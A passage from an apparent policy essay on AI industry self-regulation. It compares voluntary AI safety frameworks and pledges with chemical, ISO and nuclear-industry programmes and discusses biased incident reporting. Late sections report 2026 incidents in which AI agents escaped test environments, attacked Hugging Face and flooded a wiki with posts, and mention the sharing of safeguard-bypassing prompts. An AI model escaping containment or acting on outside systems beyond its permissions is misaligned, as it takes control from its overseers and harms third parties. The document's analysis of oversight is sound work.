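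Membership did not appear to make firms cleaner. Members' relative emissions improved by 0.045 units a year less than those of non-members. Over six years, that difference would add up to about a third of the standard deviation between firms, which was 0.8 units. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each firm with itself over time, but that test relied on only the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme did not help, but weak evidence that it did harm.

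Members were still reducing their pollution. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme led activists and other outsiders to concentrate on firms that had not joined, in which case membership would have protected firms from outside pressure. A less damning possibility is that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start than they were.

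Comparisons of this kind are difficult because firms chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by using instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If Dow Chemical faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it may be more likely to join the programme, but that pressure does not itself clean up Dow's plant in Louisiana. The method would mislead if Dow applied in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, so the researchers ran statistical checks for this.

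The published study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. The draft used a smaller sample, and most of its estimates showed no clear effect. Its worst estimates were a 7 to 9 per cent increase in air pollution relative to a plant's workforce. Neither version found that members became cleaner on average.

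### Why accidents fell and pollution did not

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. They studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

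This estimate is uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and member plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimate shows a benefit only because the modelled rate for members' plants without the programme is higher still, at 4.31. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods find that the programme reduced accidents, but the first estimate of the reduction is more than four times the second.

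Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that members did better on accidents than on pollution because of the costs and benefits that firms already faced under regulation. The programme's design cannot explain the difference, since the same firms had signed the same codes and neither area had outside checks. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and firms can reduce accidents cheaply if managers pay more attention to safety, because workers also want to avoid injury. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the pollutants, so a firm that cut them might gain nothing.

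If this explanation is right, a voluntary code works where it draws managers' attention to something already profitable, and companies are most likely to comply in name only where the benefit goes to outsiders. AI developers would then probably comply better with promises to prevent embarrassing failures in their own products than with promises to prevent a biological attack by one of millions of users.

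### What outside audits add

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is a useful comparison because a facility needs an independent auditor to certify it. Like Responsible Care, the standard prescribes management procedures but sets no limit on emissions. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, examined more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's past record and its choice to seek certification. The title refers to the standard's limited powers, since it requires audits but does not require anyone to publish them.

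Responsible Care later adopted audits too, with less encouraging results. The chemical association had long argued that a firm's own commitment should be enough, but it made outside certification mandatory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members' facilities with others before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

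These findings can both be right. Members of Responsible Care already had private reasons to prevent accidents, so the new auditors may have found little to correct, whereas ISO 14001 audits concerned pollution, where firms were more tempted to neglect their promises. Audits therefore seem more likely to help with promises that a company would prefer not to keep. But the two schemes also differ in other ways, so these studies do not isolate the effect of audits. A company can seek ISO certification for one well-run plant, while the chemical association required its members to take part in Responsible Care.

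Penalties may influence who joins as well as how members behave. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four American trade programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and concluded that a credible threat of expulsion could limit adverse selection. The sample was small and the programmes differed in more than their penalties, but the conclusion is consistent with the membership example, in which a company that expects to be caught and punished has less to gain from a false label.

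Andrew King, one of the researchers who first tested Responsible Care, later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He added that they need clear and impartial checks on compliance. The American nuclear operators' institute, for instance, had a government regulator behind it. Public anger motivated the founders of Responsible Care, but in its early years the programme had almost no way to discipline members once they had joined.

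### What companies did with their White House pledges

AI companies made their first major joint pledges to a government in 2023, when the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen of them. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in 2024. The commitments covered testing, information sharing, security and public reporting, but neither the companies nor the government set up a way to check whether anyone kept them.

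In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on about three quarters of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

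Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores are poor evidence of neglect, because companies have their own reasons to prevent the theft of a valuable model and to keep their defences secret. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights, disclose nothing and still score zero. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect.

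The indicators on information sharing give a better picture of nominal compliance, because they run from joining a forum to handing over something useful.

| Indicator | Companies that met it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

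All sixteen companies met the easiest indicator because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the hardest, through agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Some companies may have shared information with the government in private, but many more companies joined the consortium than visibly contributed to it.

As in the chemical industry, companies most reliably kept the promise that served their own interests. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only Google and Inflection met the indicator for empowering a trust and safety team, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not meet it.

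The scores also fell with each round of signing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. This could reflect adverse selection, with weaker companies joining once the pledge had a good reputation. But Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and testing for adverse selection requires comparing them with companies that stayed out. The commitments also suited several companies in the second group less well, such as Adobe and Salesforce, which mainly sell business software.

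In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, the seven graded developers that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments average 1.45 on a four-point scale, while the two that did not, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, average 0.67. This rough comparison shows the opposite of adverse selection, although Mistral, which signed, scored lowest of all. Nine developers are too few to settle the matter. The index also favours signatories to some extent, because publishing a safety framework raises a company's score and signatories had promised to publish one.

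### Missed deadlines and softer wording

Six of the twenty Seoul signatories still had no safety framework ten months after the February 2025 deadline, and by June 2026 Mistral and Z.ai were almost sixteen months late.

These companies could have produced a document fairly easily. METR has written example drafts, including one for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, and a company without anyone who knows how to write a framework could start from one of them. But the company would still need staff to carry out the policy, and templates also make nominal compliance easier.

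A missing framework is a breach that outsiders are certain to detect but that carries no penalty. It may damage the scheme less than a thin framework does. King and Lenox describe how a shared standard can act as a smoke screen by making companies look alike to people who cannot see inside them. Anyone can see that Mistral has no framework, but it takes an expert to see that Cohere promises much less in its framework than Anthropic does. A customer who knows only that Cohere and Anthropic both met the Seoul deadline would trust them equally.

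A company that has published a framework can also weaken its requirements. xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, which changed "would" to "may" in describing how the company would respond to an imminent threat of serious harm. A company that says only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system can leave the system running without breaking its word. A later audit of whether xAI follows its framework would therefore find less to criticise, even if xAI's practices had not changed.

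xAI is far from alone in this. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments when they revised their frameworks without clearly explaining why, and that most use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development. Some of this caution is reasonable, since nobody knows exactly what future models will require. But without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Discretionary wording is also common among companies with large safety teams, so it is not a reliable sign that a member is immature.

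### Whether mature members leave

In the chemical industry, King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving Responsible Care to protect their reputations, although the simplest version of the membership example predicts that careful companies will leave a scheme once it has too many careless members. The number of participating firms in their data rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The firms that did leave tended to be dirtier than non-members, much like those that stayed.

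Voluntary schemes may last despite free riding partly because some firms value the scheme's survival more than others do. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a later study of trade-association programmes, finds that chemical firms stay in to maintain an institution that benefits the whole industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a similar theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson. In the model, a critical number of firms keep their promises even though others free ride, because the firms that comply would suffer most from the stricter regulation that might follow if the scheme failed.

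In the membership example, suppose one large company has so much at stake that its benefit from membership is 9 units times the share of mature members, instead of 6 units times that share. With four mature members out of ten, it receives 3.6 and pays 3 to comply, so it stays at a share where the other mature members would leave. But the scheme then depends on that company, whose benefit falls each time another mature member leaves. If one does, three of the remaining nine members are mature, so the company receives 3 and only breaks even.

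Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked AI developers, were all still signatories to the Seoul commitments in mid-2026, alongside companies that had ignored the deadline for more than a year. Leaving would have attracted bad publicity and gained them little, because the commitments already let each company rewrite its own framework. Instead, all four weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. This fits the version of the example in which mature members reduce their effort and keep the label.

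The fit does not prove that weak members caused the retreat. Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy, but none was that other signatories had devalued its signature. AI developers may also share less of a common reputation than chemical firms did in the 1980s. They are few and well known, and several organisations publish rankings of them, so Mistral's missing framework probably does little to reduce trust in Anthropic.

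Mature developers can also gain a more exclusive label while keeping the common one. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent in Wang and colleagues' study, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Forum membership itself helped companies meet some of the information-sharing indicators, so the true difference is probably somewhat smaller. Four companies founded the Forum in July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, so it was not created to get away from weak signatories. But its members can still cooperate there if the wider commitments lose their value, so they have even less need to resign publicly.

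## How safety practice spreads from mature developers to others

A developer with weak safety institutions can improve by copying a working policy, hiring people who have run one, or meeting the demands of its customers or rivals. If this happens often enough, the differences in maturity among AI developers are temporary, and the norms only have to last until the less mature developers catch up. But a developer can easily adopt the wording of a safety policy without having the staff, procedures and authority to apply it.

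### Imitation and cascades

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained why organisations in the same field grow alike. Some change because a government or a powerful partner makes them, and some because their professional staff had similar training. Others don't know which methods work, so they copy an organisation that looks successful or legitimate. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Japan's modernising government modelled its courts and police on those of France and its navy on Britain's.

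Nobody knows which safeguards would prevent an AI catastrophe. A company writing its first safety framework can defend its choices by pointing to Anthropic or OpenAI. However, DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations facing this kind of uncertainty to copy one another even without evidence that the copied practice works. Similar frameworks are therefore weak evidence that developers have become safer.

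Imitation can also spread a loophole. All four top-ranked developers now make some of their safety commitments conditional on what rivals do. They may have adopted these conditions independently, but a newcomer that copies any of the four will probably copy the condition too.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread among states in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners first persuade a few governments. After a tipping point, many others follow in a cascade, largely because they want to be respectable members of the international community, and eventually people take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, including some whose support is essential. About 60 states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

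A third of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments would be about seven companies. METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies. A later METR list, made between February and August 2025 while xAI's framework was still a draft, included eleven. By December 2025, only Nvidia had joined them.

The norm passed the supposed tipping point and then almost stopped spreading, with eight signatories still lacking a framework. The timing of adoption fits the February 2025 deadline better than a cascade. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, whose participation the norm needs, had not signed.

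### Staff and customers

Staff who change employers can bring unwritten knowledge, such as how to tell a real warning from a faulty test. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic's. The frameworks may resemble each other partly because the two companies had people with similar training and concerns.

Safety staff who change jobs do not necessarily move to the developers that need them most. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. Evaluators are likely to prefer companies that listen to them, and rich companies can pay them more. Staff moves can therefore widen the gap between developers.

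New employees also cannot bring the authority they had in a previous job. An evaluator who left Aldgate for Brook would know how to run the biological test and who ought to see a bad result, but Brook's product manager could still launch the model.

Customers can demand more of a developer's safety practices than a skilled employee can. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and suppliers that refused risked losing the automakers' business. A government or a large bank could similarly refuse to buy from an AI developer that lacks an audited release procedure.

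This channel is limited because most customers ask for proof only of what protects them. A bank wants to know that a model is reliable and keeps the bank's data secret, but it loses little if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon. People who download an open-weight model may have no contract with its developer. Customer pressure is therefore likely to improve security and reliability sooner than safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

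### A shared reputation

Companies have a selfish reason to improve their rivals' conduct if the public blames a whole industry for one member's accident. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), a study of the American chemical industry, Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one company hurt the share prices of others, and that this damage shrank after the industry created the Responsible Care programme. Other studies found that the programme did not make its members cleaner on average, so an industry may be able to protect its reputation without improving its conduct.

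Suppose Brook has a 10 per cent chance each year of a serious incident that would lose Aldgate trust worth 12 units. Aldgate could halve that chance by spending 0.5 units a year on training Brook's staff, which would save it an expected 0.6 units a year. But if customers could tell the two companies apart, and Aldgate would lose only 2 units from an incident, the training would save just 0.1 units a year, less than Aldgate spent on it. Public rankings of AI developers may therefore weaken careful companies' motive to train others, even as they reward those companies for their care.

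Airlines are an example of how a shared reputation can motivate companies to improve safety, according to the 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The whole industry suffers if passengers distrust one airline. In the 1950s only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 airlines operated ten to twenty times as many flights but had only four or five major accidents a year, so the rate per flight had fallen by more than 95 per cent. Better aircraft and government supervision also contributed, so a shared reputation explains only part of the improvement.

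Safety practice spread less successfully in offshore drilling. For years the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, resisted a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system. Many companies in the Gulf of Mexico already used such systems in the North Sea or Canada, so those that held back in the Gulf knew about the practice. Shell voluntarily extended one such approach to its American operations, but the government made safety management systems compulsory only after the 2010 disaster.

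### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest case of an industry raising safety standards among its weaker members is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how INPO changed the industry. The title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when another one anywhere could have turned the public and the government against all of them.

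INPO's main method is peer inspection. Teams that include experienced staff from other utilities regularly spend about two weeks at a plant, watching operators work and interviewing managers. They also examine how well the company's headquarters supports the plant. A visiting engineer can recognise excuses that might satisfy an outsider and can take good ideas back to their own utility, so inspections spread skills as well as finding faults.

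INPO then rates the plant. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed annual meeting where chief executives see the operators ranked from best to worst. A chief executive with a poor rating faces colleagues who know that his plant endangers theirs. The public does not see the ratings. INPO has argued that staff speak more freely in private, though secrecy also removes pressure from customers and neighbours.

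The utilities' mutual insurer also requires them to belong to INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, backs up both organisations. It keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut a plant down.

INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO judged the company's recovery plan inadequate, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, took his criticism to the company's board. The company's two most senior executives soon left, and the plant reopened in 1989.

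Peer pressure alone had failed for years at Peach Bottom. INPO's criticism became effective after the regulator shut the plant down, because the owner was then losing money every day and needed to convince others that it had changed. But the regulator ordered only the shutdown. INPO helped bring about a change of leadership, which a rule against operators sleeping on the job could not have done.

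American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that INPO's current and former leaders credited self-regulation with the improvement when they addressed the oil spill commission. Those leaders had a stake in that conclusion, and federal regulation had also become stricter over the same period. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The system also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

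The oil spill commission considered recommending a similar institute for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

### What AI developers lack

AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO, but not the most important ones.

| Condition | American nuclear operators | AI developers in 2026 |
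|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure | One accident could threaten every plant | Partial: the public may blame the industry, but can tell leading companies apart |
| Membership | Every operator | Six companies in the Frontier Model Forum |
| Peer inspection | Regular visits to every plant | No regular inspections |
| Ratings | Chief executives see how their peers rank | Outsiders publish rankings, which companies may ignore |
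| Insurance | A mutual insurer uses the ratings | No comparable common insurer |
| Regulator | Can close any plant | None with comparable power over all leading developers |
| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies at the time | Direct rivals, often in the same markets |

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results, which is the closest AI developers have come to peer inspection. Neither company inspected the other's committees or records. At Brook, an outside test of the model might have confirmed the danger without revealing that nobody was responsible for acting on it.

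Competition may be the hardest difference between the nuclear and AI industries to remove. In the 1980s, a utility in Georgia lost nothing by helping one in Ohio run its reactor better. But an AI developer that let a rival's engineers examine its testing could reveal what its next model can do. Nuclear operators also had a clearer idea of good practice, much of it from the US Navy's reactors, whereas AI developers still disagree about how to measure some of the main risks.

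### What spread from one framework to another

The published frameworks show that developers borrow from each other, but they have borrowed some elements more than others. The counts in the table come from METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

| Content | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Chemical or biological weapons as a risk | 11 |
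| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| AI that automates AI research as a risk | 6 |

Some developers' safety frameworks closely resemble each other. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon calls its "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft grades dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels that OpenAI used in its first framework. In both frameworks, "medium" meant that a model could help experts with known biological threats. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so OpenAI's framework would have been an obvious model for its own.

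Developers' safety frameworks can also be similar for reasons other than imitation. Companies considering the same technology may worry about the same weapons, and all of them could read METR's guidance. California law and the European Union's code of practice now also call for capability thresholds, which will make future frameworks more alike whether or not developers learn from each other.

More developers have copied lists of risks than promises to test a model's full capabilities. To keep such a promise, a company needs skilled people with enough time to push a model as hard as a determined attacker would. Even fewer developers have a framework that clearly describes an executive in charge of risk.

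### What the Frontier Model Forum passes on

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI developers have to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee in June that the forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Nvidia are not members, and neither is any developer based outside the United States.

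The Frontier Model Forum's issue briefs and technical reports cover the practical content of a framework, including how to set thresholds and assess capabilities. In March 2025 it published a brief on how developers might report the results of biological safety tests. Non-members can read these documents, so a small company doesn't have to work out every method itself, though it still has to find people to apply them.

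More sensitive knowledge goes only to members of the Frontier Model Forum. Their information-sharing agreement of March 2025 followed about a year of work by experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can share information such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, signs of a cyberattack, and findings about a model's ability to help with weapons.

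The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of prompts that get past safeguards, and have used shared material to develop guidance and test data on biological and cyber risks. The update gives no figures for how much each company contributed or what it changed as a result. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

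Sharing safety information among Forum members can widen the gap between developers, because it helps companies that already have the staff to use it. All six members commit in their frameworks to testing for a model's full capabilities, but only one of the six non-members with frameworks, G42, does. Membership may not be the cause of this difference, since large developers with experienced safety teams were more likely to join.

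The Forum planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. This could narrow the gap more than another public report would, but members also have reasons to keep some rivals out. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that were copying their models. If so, members were cooperating against some of the developers that the norms most need to reach.

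### The Chinese industry commitments

Chinese developers have adopted much of the language of the Seoul commitments through a separate document. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Scott Singer compared the two texts for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Signatories of both promise to test models by attacking them, to be open about what models can and cannot do, and to build organisations that look after safety. Some passages are identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

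The Chinese commitments go further than the Seoul commitments on data security and have a specific provision on open-source models. But they do not share the Seoul commitments' focus on thresholds, or red lines, and on what a company will do when a model crosses one. This was the part most likely to stop a release, and it spread least. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to help the economy.

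The signatories may still have stronger reasons to comply than the wording suggests. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by that ministry led the work. The alliance drafted a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably treat the new commitments as an early version of a law.

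Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, but none of the three had a framework at the end of 2025. DeepSeek said nothing about safety tests for its v3.2 model, a year after signing the Chinese commitments. Even if it had tested the model privately, that would not meet the promise of openness in those commitments.

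Safety practice may have spread further than safety frameworks alone would indicate, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have dedicated safety teams but no framework. Building a team is harder than writing a document, but nobody outside the two companies knows whether their teams can delay a release.

### Whether the laggards are catching up

The available grades suggest that the gap has widened. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found a "clear and growing divide" between three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other five it graded. The institute linked the divide to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety work and uneven use of thorough tests.

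The gap had widened by the summer of 2026. On the institute's four-point scale, its letter grades put the leading three companies about 1.3 points ahead of the other five in the winter edition and about 1.6 points ahead in the summer edition, or about 1.5 using the exact summer scores. The institute changed some indicators between editions, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Among the other five, Meta improved while xAI declined.

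The laggards have been catching up in capability, at least in hacking, so they may build dangerous models before they build the institutions to control them. Comparing the frameworks of leaders and laggards could also give a false impression of progress, because the leaders' weaker pause commitments make the two groups look more alike without any improvement by the laggards.

### How developers reacted to the incidents of 2026

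If AI developers believed they shared a reputation, a serious incident at one should have made the others act. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments. After Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the idea. Elon Musk of xAI proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release, which would bring the industry closer to INPO's peer inspections.

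OpenAI also said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 and planned to do so without government oversight. INPO, by contrast, had a regulator's backing.

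The three companies had reasons to cooperate besides a shared reputation. Each had to answer for incidents of its own. The White House had also told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. A plan for a joint public-private regulator had stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected.

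The planned membership does not fit well with the idea of a shared reputation. Companies that feared an accident at a weaker rival would want that rival inspected early. Yet Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to face the first round of assessments, though they might later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried instead that the new body would become a barrier to competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had a similar concern about the antitrust exemption that Anthropic wanted for cooperation on safety.

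Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong incentives to develop AI at a safe pace without coordination. This may be true of accidents that harm only the company responsible, but when companies share a reputation, one company's accident also harms the others. Investors showed little sign of expecting such harm to spread, since Anthropic's share sale succeeded four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could repeat Barnett and King's test by measuring how the share price moves after an incident at another developer.

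## How unequal capacity distorts incident reporting

A developer can report only the incidents it notices. Developers that monitor their models closely therefore tend to have more to report than those that don't, even when their models misbehave equally often. If customers, journalists and regulators judge developers by the number of incidents reported, they will think worse of the ones that monitor closely.

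### From an event to a lesson

Before outsiders can learn from an incident, someone has to notice it, classify it, tell the people affected and the public, and fix what went wrong. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) leaves its test environment one weekend and writes to a stranger's website, and that this happens at both Aldgate, the careful developer in the earlier examples, and Brook, the careless one.

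At Aldgate a monitoring program flags the traffic, and the engineer on call looks at it on Sunday morning. Aldgate's written criteria count any unauthorised contact with an outside system as an incident, whether or not it did damage, so she logs it. The head of risk tells the website's owner on Monday and publishes a short account within two weeks. Aldgate then repairs the test environment, searches its old logs for the same pattern and finds three earlier cases.

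Brook deletes its test logs after a week, and nobody reads them unless a test crashes. If the website's owner complains, the email goes to a customer support desk that has no instructions for handling it. An engineer who happened to see the traffic might treat it as a curious result and mention it in a research paper months later. Brook's next team builds its test environment the same way because nobody has told them about the fault.

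Mature developers can fail at these steps too. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its platform on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

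In another case, OpenAI noticed the problem but classified it in a way that delayed disclosure. Starting on 24 May, its agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI published nothing about the incident until independent researchers disclosed it on 4 September.

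OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as a research matter, which it would normally describe in papers and model documentation. It publicly acknowledged the episode about eleven weeks after the first visit from its network. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and announced it a day after linking it to its agents. The wiki episode was much less serious, but the choice of category largely determined how long outsiders had to wait.

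OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, covers behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide whether to investigate and disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company set no deadline for complex cases, which probably include the most serious ones.

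Developers also differ in what they have promised to tell governments. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute describes an Anthropic procedure in which an incident commander assembles a response team and reports to the authorities within legal deadlines. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated risk to the public. This commitment covers dangerous capabilities, but not necessarily an agent that escapes from a test. The institute found no commitment by xAI or Mistral to notify governments.

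OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on external reporting, so the survey answer may be incomplete. Chinese developers have a legal duty to report unlawful content and misuse by their customers, but the institute notes that these rules were not designed for catastrophic risks.

Lessons can also fail to pass between companies. A contractor that runs tests for several developers may see the same fault at each, but its contracts may forbid it from telling one client about another. Each developer would then have to discover the fault for itself, and one like Brook might never do so.

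### Why the careful developer looks worse

Suppose two developers, Aldgate and Brook, each have 50 incidents in a year. Aldgate detects and reports 40 of them, and Brook detects and reports 5. Aldgate is probably safer, because it can correct the causes of 40 incidents while Brook can correct the causes of only 5. But judged by their reports, Aldgate looks eight times worse.

The comparison also discourages improvement. If Brook hired a monitoring team that raised its detection rate from 10 to 80 per cent and helped halve its incidents to 25, the number it reports would still rise from 5 to 20. A newspaper could accurately report that fourfold increase and make Brook look less safe when it had become safer.

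Developers can help correct this distortion by publishing how much they monitor as well as what they find. If Aldgate reviews 80 per cent of its agents' activity and Brook reviews 10 per cent, readers can see that the two counts are not comparable. Scaling the counts up in proportion would not fix this, because a company with few reviewers will sensibly examine its riskiest tests first, and incidents probably occur at a lower rate in the activity it doesn't review.

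An auditor could measure detection more directly by planting harmless simulated incidents and counting how many the developer notices. In the table, the auditor plants 20 at each developer. The estimated total is the number of real incidents reported divided by the share of planted ones detected.

| | Aldgate | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents reported | 40 | 5 |
| Planted incidents detected (of 20) | 16 | 2 |
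| Estimated total of real incidents | 50 | 50 |
| Range, using a 95% interval for the detection rate | 42 to 71 | 16 to about 400 |

The two estimates are the same, but Brook's is nearly useless because a developer that detects 2 of 20 planted incidents might have a true detection rate anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent. Weak monitoring therefore makes a developer's record look better and its true number of incidents harder to estimate. The auditor would have to plant far more incidents at Brook to narrow the range.

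Outside researchers provide another check. Suppose they find ten of Aldgate's incidents, and Aldgate can show from dated records that it already knew about eight. Aldgate then probably detects about 80 per cent of its incidents. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method would somewhat overstate developers' detection rates, because both the company and outsiders are more likely to notice the most conspicuous incidents.

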